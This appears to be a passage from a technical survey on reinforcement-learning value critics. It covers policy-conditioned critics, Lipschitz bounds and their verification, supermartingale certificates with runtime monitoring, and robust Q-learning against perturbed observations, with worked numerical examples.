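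Some tasks required only a few probe states. With five instead of 200, the final return fell only from 349 to 314 on Swimmer and from 2,969 to 2,790 on the hopper, but the walker required at least 50 for a return above 2,000. In another experiment, a new Swimmer policy learned to copy a near-optimal policy's actions in three probe states. Its return was 355, compared with 364 for the original.

However, a fingerprint records only what a policy does in the probe states. Two walkers that act identically in every probe state get the same prediction from the critic, even if one of them steps off a ledge in some other state. Gradient ascent changes the policy's weights, and therefore its actions in all states, but the critic's prediction responds only to changes in the policy's actions in the probe states.

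The main protection is again to keep collecting data near the current policy. The algorithm also samples recent episodes more often when it trains the critic. Without this, failed policies with very short episodes can fill most of the dataset on tasks such as the hopper. Compared with using raw weights, fingerprinting alone improved results on Swimmer, while the sampling rule was important on the hopper. The full method scored higher than DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on the hopper (2,969 to 1,634) but much lower on HalfCheetah (3,067 to 10,695).

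### Thousands of policies at once

Bohlinger and Peters, in *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions* (February 2025), return to using the policy's raw weights as input and train on far more data. They report running 4,096 copies of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, on one graphics processor, each with a differently perturbed policy. The critic predicts a policy's undiscounted return, which is at most 1,000. The method needed at least 2,048 copies to perform well, and with fewer it struggled to reach a quarter of the maximum return. With all 4,096 copies, it was competitive with PPO and Soft Actor-Critic.

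Several of Bohlinger and Peters's changes keep the search close to the data. They clip every policy weight to between -0.1 and 0.1, limit the random change in each weight to 30 per cent of its size, and shrink the policy's learning rate during training. They train the critic only on the latest 4,096 policies. They consider clipping essential for stability because the weights otherwise keep growing.

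Clipping limits how far the search can go but not how steeply the critic's value estimates can change inside the permitted region. That region is also large, with opposite corners a distance of 20 apart for a policy with 10,000 weights.

They also tried 200 learned probe states, which did worse than raw weights. Giving the critic both inputs helped, but it still performed poorly. These results conflict with the earlier ones on fingerprinting, and they don't explain why. The amount of data may matter, since 4,096 fresh policies per batch cover the space of weights much better than one policy per episode. Bohlinger and Peters did not train new policies against a frozen critic, so their results don't show how well the critic extrapolates to better policies.

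### Functional critics

*Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Bai, Han and colleagues, September 2025) combined a policy input with modern actor-critic training methods. The critic runs a policy network in 512 learned probe states and takes as input the network's actions and the activity of its last two layers. An encoder condenses these into 128 numbers, which the critic combines with a state and an action to predict Q. The training target is the recorded reward plus gamma times the value that a slowly updated copy of the critic predicts for the same policy in the next state. Because the policy is an input, each recorded step can train the critic on several policies.

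The system trains ten policies and ten critics together. At every update, each policy follows the gradient of a randomly chosen critic, through both its action and the policy input. An overvaluation in one critic therefore affects a given policy in only about a tenth of its updates, although errors that all the critics share would still affect it. Bai and colleagues chose this design to improve exploration and did not test whether it reduces overvaluation.

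Bai and colleagues compared their system with strengthened versions of two standard algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic and TD3, on eight tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids. Over four runs per task, its average return matched or exceeded that of the best alternative on every task. All the systems used the same number of critics and updates, but the new system did more computation per update because it reused each step for all ten policies. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the policy input. A 2023 benchmark by Griesbach found that earlier policy-conditioned methods were not competitive with TD3, and Bai and colleagues got similar results in preliminary tests. They did not test how a frozen critic performs on policies better than those it trained on.

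Their theory includes a more direct safeguard for critics that are linear in known features of the policy, state and action. It assumes that these features and their derivatives are Lipschitz in the policy's parameters. The algorithm evaluates a reference policy, then updates the policy by gradient ascent on the critic. At each step it calculates Δ, which measures how much the critic's remaining error can distort the gradient at the current policy. Once Δ exceeds 2, the algorithm stops the ascent and evaluates the current policy as the new reference.

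This works like a trust region whose size depends on how reliable the critic's gradient is. The neural system in the main experiments doesn't calculate Δ. In a small additional test, Bai and colleagues tried only a related check, where the system skips collecting new data if the old data cover the current policy well enough. This made learning more efficient on the one task they tested.

### Smooth critics and rough returns

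Limiting the critic's slope would prevent false sharp peaks in its estimates, but the true return may change faster than the limit allows. If two policies are a distance d apart and their returns differ by D, a critic with a Lipschitz constant of L must be off by at least (D - L × d)/2 for one of them. On the ridge, a controller with no push has a return of 100, and one with a constant push of one millionth has a return of 17.3. A critic with L = 1,000 must therefore be off by at least 41 for one of them. A critic that is right about both needs an L of nearly 83 million.

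A constant that large barely constrains the critic elsewhere. Suppose the data contain two controllers whose pushes differ by 0.01 and whose returns are both low. The critic could still predict the highest possible return halfway between them. If training happened to produce such a peak, gradient ascent could climb it even though the policies there earn no more.

This problem may affect some of the tasks above, since Wang and colleagues found fractal returns on the hopper. Faccio and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that random actions can smooth the return, but they used deterministic policies for their main experiments because they expected less noisy returns to be easier to learn from. Their results with randomised policies were often worse.

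None of these five works measures or limits the critic's Lipschitz constant in the policy input. Tang and colleagues assume that the critic's error has a finite Lipschitz constant, and Bai and colleagues assume Lipschitz features in their theory. Bohlinger and Peters clip the policy's weights, not the critic's. Spectral normalization could limit the critic's Lipschitz constant by restricting how much each layer can stretch its input.

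Even then, the limit would not show that a climb had improved the policy. Suppose the critic and the true return both have a Lipschitz constant of 10, and the search moves a distance of 0.2 from a tested policy. The critic's prediction can rise by as much as 2 while the true return falls by as much as 2. Guaranteeing a gain requires a limit on the error in the critic's slope, which Δ provides in the linear theory.

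## Building and checking a Lipschitz bound in a value network

Engineers can limit the Lipschitz constant of any critic, whether its input describes a state, an action or a whole policy. The upper limit has to come from the network's weights, because even if they measure the critic's slope at many inputs, there may be a steeper slope between them.

### Multiplying the layers' constants

Most networks alternate linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector, and the activation function then changes each number separately. The most common activation, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. If one function has a Lipschitz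 constant of 3 and the next has a constant of 2, the two in sequence have a constant of at most 6. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network.

The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far higher than a network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, a network can compute |x| with two ReLU units, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, -x), which is √2 times as long as x, so its spectral norm is √2. The last layer adds two numbers, and its spectral norm is also √2, because it turns the pair (1, 1), of length √2, into 2. The product is 2, but |x| never changes faster than x, so its true constant is 1. Ten such blocks in a row still compute |x|, but their bound is 2^10 = 1,024.

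The product gives the total stretch if every layer receives a change in the direction it stretches most. The adding layer stretches a change most when both its inputs change equally. But only one of the two ReLU units is active for any given x, so only one input changes at a time, and the layer doesn't stretch that change.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews a refinement that takes these directions into account. If adjacent layers were very wide and their directions were random and unrelated, the refinement would lower the bound by a factor of about π at each junction between layers, or about 30,000 in total for ten layers. In trained networks the directions are related, so this figure only roughly indicates how loose the product can be.

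Some layers have no finite Lipschitz constant to multiply. Attention layers, which language models use to combine information from different tokens, multiply functions of the input by one another, so their slope grows with the size of the input. The known bounds hold only for inputs up to a given size, and they get weaker as the text gets longer.

### Exact constants and tighter bounds

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every network. A ReLU network is linear wherever the on-off pattern of its units stays the same. Its constant is the steepest slope over all the patterns that some input can produce, and 512 units have 2^512 conceivable patterns. LipMIP, an integer-programming method, finds the exact constant on a bounded region for some measures of distance, but it requires so much computation that it is practical only for small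 networks.

LipSDP, published in 2019, replaces each on-off choice with the weaker condition that when a ReLU unit's input changes by d, its output changes by an amount between 0 and d. It then looks for the smallest constant that these conditions guarantee by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices that computers can solve reliably at moderate sizes.

We can work out its answer for |x| by hand. If x changes by d, one unit's output changes by an amount between 0 and d, and the other's by an amount between -d and 0. Their sum therefore changes by at most d in either direction, which gives the correct constant of 1. Applying the same argument to each block in turn gives 1 for all ten blocks, whereas multiplying spectral norms gave 1,024.

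### Enforcing a constant during training

Even a tight bound is large if the trained network is steep, so engineers often limit the Lipschitz constant during training. Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, which makes the product of the norms 1. To allow a constant of up to L, engineers can then multiply the critic's final output by L.

Power iteration is the usual way to estimate a spectral norm. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. The estimate approaches the true norm from below. For example, a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged has a norm of 2, and power iteration starting from the direction (1, 1) gives successive estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. If an engineer stopped at 1.58 and divided the matrix by that estimate,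 the layer could still stretch vectors by a factor of 1.26, and ten such layers could stretch them by a factor of 10.5.

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in bounds, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn that such underestimates create a false sense of security, and they recommend methods that approach the norm from above. The code that computes a bound can also be faulty even when the mathematics is correct. The tutorial describes a formal analysis of one published certification program, which found faults that an attacker could exploit.

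Other methods add a penalty to the training loss. A gradient penalty, for example, pushes the network's slope towards a target at sampled inputs. It doesn't constrain the slope at other inputs, and because it is weighed against the main loss, training may leave a steep slope where that improves the fit. Brau and colleagues point out that such penalties give no strict bound.

A strict bound is possible if the layers are Lipschitz by construction. Training then adjusts free parameters, and a fixed formula turns them into a matrix that never lengthens a vector. In two dimensions, for example, the formula could turn a single number into a rotation by that angle, which preserves length whatever the number is. The formula has to run at every training step, but after training engineers can usually store the resulting matrices, so the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

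These limits can also restrict what a network can compute. Spectral normalization divides both layers of the |x| network by √2, which changes its output to |x|/2. The GroupSort activation avoids this shrinkage by sorting numbers instead of setting some of them to 0. Given x/√2 and -x/√2, it returns -|x|/√2 and |x|/√2, which a final layer with a norm of 1 can combine into |x|.

ReLU also works if the layer passes its input through unchanged as well, since x + 2 × ReLU(-x) equals |x|. Adding the Lipschitz constants of the two parts would give a bound of 3, but some designs guarantee a constant of 1 for layers of this form. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that networks built this way can approximate any single-output function with a constant of at most 1 on a bounded region. Critics usually have one output, so in principle a critic with a hard limit can still approximate any value function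 that respects the limit on such a region.

### What constrained critics gain and lose

*Explicit Lipschitz Value Estimation Enhances Policy Robustness Against Perturbation* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2024) adds a smoothness penalty to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). For each recorded state, the method shifts every measurement by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers the critic's output. The penalty is λ times the square of the resulting drop. The method also uses the critic's values at shifted states in its Bellman targets, which prepares the policy for small differences between the simulator and reality.

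In the main experiments, ε was 0.005 and λ was 0.1. If the shift lowers the critic's output by 0.5, the penalty is 0.025, which adds about as much to the loss as a Bellman residual of 0.16. The critic can therefore keep a steep slope wherever the slope reduces the residual enough to offset the penalty.

Chen and colleagues trained policies on four simulated robots and tested them in 121 versions of each simulator with different masses and friction. SC-SAC is an earlier method that also trains policies for the worst case but has no smoothness penalty. The table shows the average reward in the original simulator and a worst-case score. The worst-case score is the lowest average reward among all versions within a given distance of the original, averaged over six distances.

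| Robot | Original: SAC | Original: SC-SAC | Original: with penalty | Worst case: SAC | Worst case: SC-SAC | Worst case: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,445 | 5,245 | 5,439 | 3,308 | 3,485 | 3,602 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,961 | 9,462 | 9,019 | 6,619 | 6,809 | 6,041 |
| Walker | 4,321 | 4,844 | 4,825 | 2,924 | 2,781 | 3,649 |
| Hopper | 2,905 | 2,795 | 3,324 | 1,266 | 1,426 | 1,943 |

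The penalty lowered reward only slightly in the original simulator, except on HalfCheetah, where the drop was larger and the new method also had the lowest worst-case score. Each update took about 16 milliseconds, compared with 10 for SAC. The experiments used only four training runs per robot, and none of the gains over SC-SAC was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The clearest gain over SAC was on the hopper, where the method without the penalty sometimes failed to beat SC-SAC. This suggests that the penalty itself helped.

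The theory behind the penalty requires gamma times the environment's Lipschitz constant to be below 1, which is a strict condition at the gamma of 0.99 that Chen and colleagues used. They acknowledge that the robots' velocities jump when a foot touches the ground, which violates the condition, but argue that the motion between contacts is smooth enough to justify the penalty.

A stricter method replaces each set of Bellman targets with the closest values that satisfy a constraint. If the targets at two points 1 apart are 0 and 10, and the Lipschitz constant may be at most 4, the closest permitted values are 3 and 7. If the constraint is that values must never fall as a bid rises, targets of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 become 0.5, 0.65 and 0.65.

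Baheri (2025) proposed this projection for offline critics in *Implicit Constraint-Aware Off-Policy Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The projection is meant to enforce smoothness as well as monotonicity, but the experiment projected only onto functions that never fall as the bid rises. The critic's smoothness came from spectral normalization. The experiment used a simulated advertising auction with 100,000 recorded bids and five possible bids, none of which had later consequences.

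The constrained critic had a return of 0.851 and no monotonicity errors, compared with 0.721 and 304 errors for Conservative Q-Learning. Replacing the projection with a penalty lowered the return to 0.789 and left 154 errors. Removing spectral normalization lowered the return to 0.827, so smoothness seems to have helped in this task. Constraining the critic too strongly, with a large fixed weight on monotonicity, still gave no errors but lowered the return to 0.742.

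However, monotonicity is the wrong constraint for part of this task. The chance of a click rises with the bid, but so does the payment. Under the paper's formulas, a bid of 0.25 earns 0.63 on average in one possible state, while the maximum bid earns 0.52. A monotone critic must assign the maximum bid a value at least as high as any other bid's, so it gets the order wrong in that state but still counts as free of errors. Under the same formulas, no bid earns more than about 0.73 on average in any state, so the reported return of 0.851 must be on another scale, which the paper does not explain.

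Baheri argues that learning still converges when each update ends with a projection. The proof has a gap, because it measures distance by the mean square in one step and by the largest difference in another. We can close this gap for exact projections onto smooth or monotone functions. Raising some targets never lowers any projected value, and adding a constant to every target adds the same constant to every projected value. So the largest difference between two projections is at most the largest difference between their targets.

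The critic can still converge to the wrong values. If the true values violate the constraint and projecting them would change them by up to b, the final critic can be off by as much as b/(1 - gamma). With gamma at 0.99 and b at 0.1, the error can be as large as 10.

### From a small Bellman residual to an accurate critic

A critic that always answers 0 is perfectly smooth, but in the ledge example its value for the careful walker is off by 100. Smoothness can even make a mistake more persistent. Suppose a network with a Lipschitz constant of 5 outputs a value for each action in a state, and the two highest values are 10 and 7. By a formula in Brau and colleagues' tutorial, the top action is guaranteed to stay on top for any change of state smaller than 3/(√2 × 5), or about 0.42. If that action is a poor choice, the critic still prefers it in every state within that distance. The tutorial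 notes that such a guarantee shows that a prediction is stable but doesn't show that it is correct.

We can check accuracy with the Bellman residual. Write q for the critic's output and Q for the true Q-function of the policy we are evaluating. The residual at a state and action is q minus the sum of the reward and gamma times the average of q at the next state and action. Suppose its size is at most e everywhere, and let D be the largest gap between q and Q. The true Q satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, so subtracting the two equations gives

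q - Q = residual + gamma × average of (q - Q) at the next step.

The right-hand side is at most e + gamma × D in size. Therefore D ≤ e + gamma × D, which rearranges to

D ≤ e/(1 - gamma).

The critic that always outputs 0 has a residual of 1 on the ledge because it misses the reward of 1. With gamma at 0.99, the bound is 100, which equals the critic's error for the careful walker. To guarantee an error of at most 1, we need a residual of at most 0.01 at every state and action.

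A small average residual doesn't guarantee accurate values. Suppose there are a million states and one action. In one state the agent earns 1 per step and stays forever, and every other state gives no reward and leads straight to it. A critic that outputs 0 everywhere has a residual of size 1 in that state and 0 in all the others, so its average residual is one millionth, but its values are wrong by at least 99 in every state. Training usually minimises an average of squared residuals over the data, so even a very low training loss doesn't establish accuracy.

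The bound also implies that if a critic is off by 41 somewhere, its residual must be at least 0.41 somewhere. Near the crest of the ridge, the value of never pushing falls so steeply that a critic with a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 must be off by at least 41, so its residual cannot be below 0.41 everywhere.

### From grid points to a whole region

In a task with continuous states, we can't compute the residual at every point. If we know a Lipschitz constant for the residual, we can compute the residual on a grid and bound how much it changes between grid points. This requires knowing the environment, including the transition probabilities when transitions are random, because a single recorded step then gives only a noisy estimate of the residual.

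Suppose transitions are deterministic, the critic has a constant of L, the reward has a constant of R, and one step of the environment and policy stretches distances between state-action pairs by at most K. The residual is q minus the reward minus gamma times q at the next pair, so its constant is at most

L + R + gamma × K × L.

For L = 10, R = 1, K = 1 and gamma = 0.99, this is 20.9. (The argument doesn't require gamma × K to be below 1, so it also applies in chaotic environments, though critics there may fail the check.)

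Suppose the state and action together have four dimensions, each ranging from 0 to 1. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 100 points along each dimension, or 100 million in total. If each grid point is at the centre of its cell, every point in the space is within 0.01 of a grid point. The residual anywhere can therefore exceed the largest residual on the grid by at most 0.209.

Even if the residual is zero at all 100 million points, the critic's error is guaranteed only to be at most 0.209/(1 - 0.99) = 20.9. Reducing this bound to 1 requires a spacing of about 0.0005 and about 19 trillion points. The simulated hopper has 11 state measurements and three motors, so even a spacing of one hundredth of each range would require 10^28 points.

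The number of grid points needed also depends on how tight the Lipschitz bound is. If the bound on the residual's Lipschitz constant is 1,024 times too high, as with the ten |x| blocks, the grid has to be 1,024 times finer. In four dimensions, that takes about a trillion times as many points.

Verification programs can often do better by bounding a network's output over a whole box of inputs, then splitting only the boxes where the bound is too weak. One technique, linear bound propagation, works through the network's layers to compute two linear functions, one that lies above the network's output and one that lies below it. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies this technique to networks that mark out a set of states where a controller can remain safe. The method verified much larger networks than tools based on general-purpose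 logic solvers could.

### Why one check does not cover every policy

The Bellman residual contains the value of the next action, which depends on the policy. Checking the residual for one policy therefore doesn't directly show that the critic is accurate for another.

A bound on the residual for one policy also gives a bound for similar policies, but a weaker one. Changing the policy changes the average of q in the next state by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the policies times the spread of q there. If the old residual is at most 0.01, the spread is 10, the TV is at most 0.01 and gamma is 0.99, then the new residual is at most 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.109. The bound on the error in q rises from 1 to 10.9.

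For deterministic controllers, the critic's Lipschitz constant gives a more useful limit. If the constant is 10 and the two controllers' actions never differ by more than 0.001, the residual rises by at most 0.99 × 10 × 0.001, or about 0.01. The error is then guaranteed to be at most about 2.

An agent that only needs a good policy can use a different check. Suppose we compute the residual with the highest-valued next action instead of the policy's action, and its size is at most e everywhere. By the same argument, q is within e/(1 - gamma) of the optimal Q-function. For the policy that always picks the critic's highest-valued action, this residual is the same as the ordinary one, so q is also within e/(1 - gamma) of that policy's Q-function. The policy's value is therefore within 2e/(1 - gamma) of the best possible. This check gives almost no information about how accurate the critic is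 for other policies.

To cover a whole class of policies, we can check a critic that takes the policy's parameters as inputs, but the grid then has to cover those parameters too. Adding four parameters to the four-dimensional example raises the number of points from 100 million to 10^16. A grid is infeasible for a neural policy with thousands of weights.

### Supermartingale certificates

Control engineers verify a related kind of function, called a supermartingale certificate, that doesn't have to predict the return. It assigns each state a number that must fall on average as the system runs. If the number is never negative and falls by at least ε per step on average until the system reaches its goal, the expected time to reach the goal is at most the starting number divided by ε.

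*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts at a distance of 10 from its target. Each step takes it 0.01 closer with probability 3/4, or 0.01 further away with probability 1/4. The distance is a certificate because it falls by 0.005 per step on average. The robot therefore reaches the target in at most 2,000 steps on average.

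The expected number of remaining steps is also a certificate, with ε = 1. It is the negative of an undiscounted value function for a reward of -1 per step. But a certificate only has to satisfy an inequality, not nearly satisfy an equation as an accurate critic must. In the robot example, the distance is a valid certificate even though it is about 200 times smaller than the number of remaining steps.

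In 2022 Mathias Lechner, Đorđe Žikelić and colleagues trained neural networks as certificates for controllers in random environments. Their program checks that, at each grid point, the certificate's value is expected to fall by more than a margin proportional to the grid spacing. They calculate this margin from the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the controller and the environment, so the expected value also falls between grid points. The program adds any point that fails the check to the training data and retrains the network. Their early test systems, such as an inverted pendulum, had two state variables, so a grid with a spacing of 0.01 needs only 10,000 points.

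*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) connects certificates directly to reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward is 1 in a goal region that the agent never leaves, and 0 elsewhere. Outside the goal, the Bellman equation gives V = gamma × the average next V, so V rises on average at each step. Subtracting V from its maximum, 1/(1 - gamma), gives a number that is never negative and falls on average.

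For example, with gamma at 0.99, an agent that needs exactly 100 more steps has a value of 100 × 0.99^100, or 36.6. After the next step, the value is 37.0, so the certificate falls from 63.4 to 63.0. Abate and colleagues extend this to more complicated tasks, such as repeatedly visiting two places while avoiding a third. Their theorems require a limit on the expected time to reach the rewarded states, so that the fall never becomes arbitrarily small.

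A learned critic satisfies the Bellman equation only approximately. Outside the goal, its estimate still rises on average if the residual is smaller than (1 - gamma) times the estimate. The residual must stay below about 0.37 at 100 steps from the goal, and below 0.0066 at 500 steps, where the value is only 0.66. This condition is therefore hardest to meet far from the goal, where discounting makes the value almost flat.

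Abate and colleagues tested their theory in a slippery maze of 20 by 20 cells, where they could solve the Bellman equation exactly. For each of eight tasks, they compared a policy that is certain to succeed with one that is not. All the certificates passed for the policies that were certain to succeed and failed for the others, including one that succeeds 83 per cent of the time. Abate and colleagues leave neural networks and continuous states to future work.

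Scale remains the main difficulty. Abate and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that existing methods for finding certificates by constrained optimisation scale poorly to large or continuous state spaces. They hope ordinary reinforcement learning can find candidates with less computation, but somebody would still have to verify each candidate over the whole region.

A verified certificate also holds only for the modeled environment. If the robot's path is steeper than the model assumes, it may slip back more often and never reach its target. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore monitor the certificate while the system runs. Their monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and at each step bets that the certificate will fall by less than it should.

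In the robot example, a slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores -1/4. If the monitor always stakes half its wealth, it multiplies that wealth by 1.375 after a slip and by 0.875 after a forward step. As long as the chance of slipping is 1/4, the expected wealth stays the same, since 0.25 × 1.375 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 1. By a standard inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 per cent. If the robot slips half the time, the monitor's wealth typically reaches 100 after about 50 steps, and the monitor raises an alarm.

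The limit on false alarms holds however long the system runs, but the monitor is not guaranteed to catch every fault, because it gets data only from the states the system visits. If the certificate is wrong just beyond a ledge, the monitor has no evidence of the error until the robot has stepped off.

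## Robust Q-learning and the values of actions not taken

A certificate for a controller usually assumes that the controller observes the true state. Real sensors have errors, and an attacker may be able to add more. If a car's GPS is off by two metres, the controller chooses an action suited to a position two metres from the car's true one.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call this setting a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In each state, an adversary chooses the agent's observation from an allowed set, such as all observations within a distance ε of the true state. The agent acts on that observation, but the environment continues from the true state.

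If the adversary always treats a given state the same way, the agent still takes each action with a fixed probability in each true state, so the agent and adversary together amount to another policy. The harm from disturbed observations is the difference in return between this policy and the agent's original one, so a bound on that difference also guarantees robustness.

### How small the change must be

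An adversary that misreports the state can reduce the value of an optimal policy to zero. In an example by Zhang and colleagues with three states and two actions, action 2 earns 1 in state 1, action 1 earns 1 in states 2 and 3, and the other action in each state earns nothing. With gamma at 0.99, the best policy is worth 100. Suppose the adversary can report any state as any other, and reports state 2 when the agent is in state 1 and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3. An agent following the best policy then always picks the wrong action and earns 0. An agent that chooses actions at random earns 50 whatever it observes.

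Also, no single policy is best against this adversary from every state. Always taking action 1 earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1, and any policy that does better from state 1 does worse from the others.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss of value in any state is at most

2 × (1 + gamma/(1 - gamma)²) × R_max × TV,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. TV is the largest total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities at a true state and at an allowed observation of it. With gamma at 0.99 and R_max at 1, the constant in front of TV is 19,802. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the theorem says something only when TV is below about 0.005. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, TV has to be below 0.0005.

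The performance difference lemma gives a constant of 10,000 for such rewards, which doubles both thresholds. If rewards can also be negative, the lemma gives 20,000. The printed constant is slightly too small in that case because the proof leaves out a factor of 1/(1 - gamma) from one term.

### Keeping the best action on top

A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs a Q-value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. The TV in a state is 0 if the top action stays the same for every allowed observation, and 1 if it can change. The theorem therefore guarantees no loss when the TV is 0, but gives no guarantee when it is 1.

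SA-DQN, Zhang and colleagues' version, therefore adds a penalty to the usual Q-learning loss. In each state, the penalty is the largest lead that any other action gains over the original top action at any allowed observation. For example, if the largest lead occurs where the network gives the original top action 9.4 and another action 9.7, the penalty is 0.3. The penalty is negative if the original top action has the highest value at every allowed observation, but it cannot fall below -c, where c is a small constant. Once the original top action leads by c everywhere, widening the gap doesn't reduce the penalty further.

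One version of SA-DQN searches for the worst observation by following the network's gradient. Another uses bound propagation to compute an upper limit on how much any other action's value could exceed the chosen action's. The table shows the second version's average scores on three Atari games, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range. An action is certified if no allowed change can make the agent choose a different one.

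| Game | DQN | DQN, attacked | SA-DQN | SA-DQN, attacked | Actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | -21 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |

On a fourth game, RoadRunner, the attack did not lower SA-DQN's score, but only 47.5 per cent of its actions were certified. The version trained by gradient search also kept its score of 21 on Pong, although none of its actions were certified. Keeping a score under a known attack is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate.

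When every action in a run is certified, no allowed attack can change the score from that starting position. If some actions are not certified, we would have to try every combination of the remaining possibilities, and three possible actions at each of ten steps give 59,049 runs. Other starting positions need their own checks. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, avoid the common term "certified defense" because the training it describes gives no certificate for unchecked data.

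The RADIAL method computes an interval for each action's value over the allowed observations and penalises overlap between the intervals. It adds a safety margin of half the difference in value between the two actions to each overlap, then multiplies the result by that difference. Suppose the chosen action is worth 10, two others are worth 9.9 and 5, and a disturbance can move each value by up to 3 in either direction. The penalty is then 0.6 for the first rival and 17.5 for the second. The penalty is small for nearly equal actions because confusing them does little harm.

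### A certificate for a policy that imitates

A bound on the policy's own Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee without checking individual states. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, apply this to policies that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. If action probabilities change by at most L in TV per unit of distance between states, and observations are off by at most ε, the loss is at most

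R_max × L × ε / (1 - gamma)².

For deterministic policies, the constant is instead (L_r + gamma × R_max × L_P/(1 - gamma))/(1 - gamma), where L_r bounds how fast rewards change with the state and action, and L_P bounds how fast the next-state probabilities change in total variation.

Wu and colleagues calculate L from the network's weights by multiplying the layers' norms. For a policy that chooses among m actions, they also multiply the result by m²/2. During training, they add a penalty whenever the product of the norms exceeds a target.

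The paper's CartPole test, in which the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, used a target of 10 and noise of 0.1. With two actions, this limits the TV to 2 × 10 × 0.1 = 2, which is no limit at all. With gamma at 0.99, a useful guarantee would require a TV below 0.01 and hence a target below 0.05. The other tests used deterministic policies on simulated robots whose motion is also deterministic, so L_P is usually infinite and the theorem does not apply.

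The training still helped. Under the worst noise tested, the average reward rose from 2,348 to 3,548 on a simulated humanoid and from 889 to 1,094 on the hopper, though results varied widely between runs. On CartPole it rose only from 186 to 207. Without noise, the rewards fell by 2 per cent or less. These gains are empirical, with no certified bound on the loss.

### An invariant critic with the wrong values

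SA-DQN and RADIAL change a critic's values to protect its choice of action. Korkmaz (2026) argues in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* that this damages the values of the actions the agent doesn't take, which Korkmaz calls counterfactual actions. Korkmaz defines a Q-function as ε-locally invariant if each state's top action stays the same at every observation within ε of that state.

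This definition is very strict if taken literally. If the states form a connected continuum, we can get from any state to any other in steps shorter than ε. An invariant agent's top action can't change at any of these steps, so the agent would take the same action everywhere. In practice, researchers check invariance only at the states an agent visits.

Korkmaz's first theorem uses two states at a distance of 1 and a critic that is linear in the state. In state 1, action 1 is worth ε/10 and action 2 is worth 0. In state 2, action 1 is worth 0.8 and action 2 is worth 1. A linear critic that is right about both states interpolates between these values, so it values action 2 above action 1 beyond a distance of ε/(2 + ε) from state 1. With ε at 0.01, that distance is about 0.005. An accurate linear critic is therefore not invariant.

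Korkmaz then changes the critic's values in state 1 to 0.8 and 0.7. The critic now values action 1 more highly for the first third of the way to state 2, so it is invariant at both states for any ε below 0.1. It still picks the right action in both, but it overestimates the value of action 1 in state 1 by a factor of 8/ε. With ε at 0.01, the critic's value is 0.8 and the true value is 0.001, which is a factor of 800.

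A much smaller change would also make the critic invariant. We can leave action 1 at its true value and lower action 2 in state 1 from 0 to -0.2ε. With ε at 0.01, action 2's value then equals action 1's only at a distance of about 0.015, which is outside the allowed disturbance. The largest error in this critic is 0.002, compared with 0.799 in Korkmaz's.

So the theorem proves that an exact linear critic can fail to be invariant and that a very inaccurate one can be invariant, but not that invariance requires large errors. The definition concerns only which action ranks first, so multiplying every value by 1,000 would not change whether a critic is invariant. An agent that takes the wrong action in state 1 loses only 0.001.

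### When the penalty reorders inferior actions

Korkmaz's second example examines the training loss. It has two states and three actions, and every action leads to the other state. We can choose numbers that fit the theorem's conditions, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. The best action, worth 1, is action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other. In both states, action 3 is worth 0.10 and the remaining action is worth 0.09.

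The critic has a separate list of weights for each action. Suppose we increase the weights for actions 1 and 2 by 10 per cent and reduce those for action 3 by 10 per cent. The best action's value rises from 1 to 1.1, action 3's falls from 0.1 to 0.09, and the worst action's rises from 0.09 to 0.099. The worst action now ranks above action 3, and the best action is overvalued.

In Korkmaz's version of the loss, the penalty per state is -0.76 for the right critic and -0.85 for the wrong one, while the average squared Bellman residual rises from 0 to only 0.007. The wrong critic therefore has the lower loss. Korkmaz proves that examples like this exist, with the best action overvalued by less than 25 per cent.

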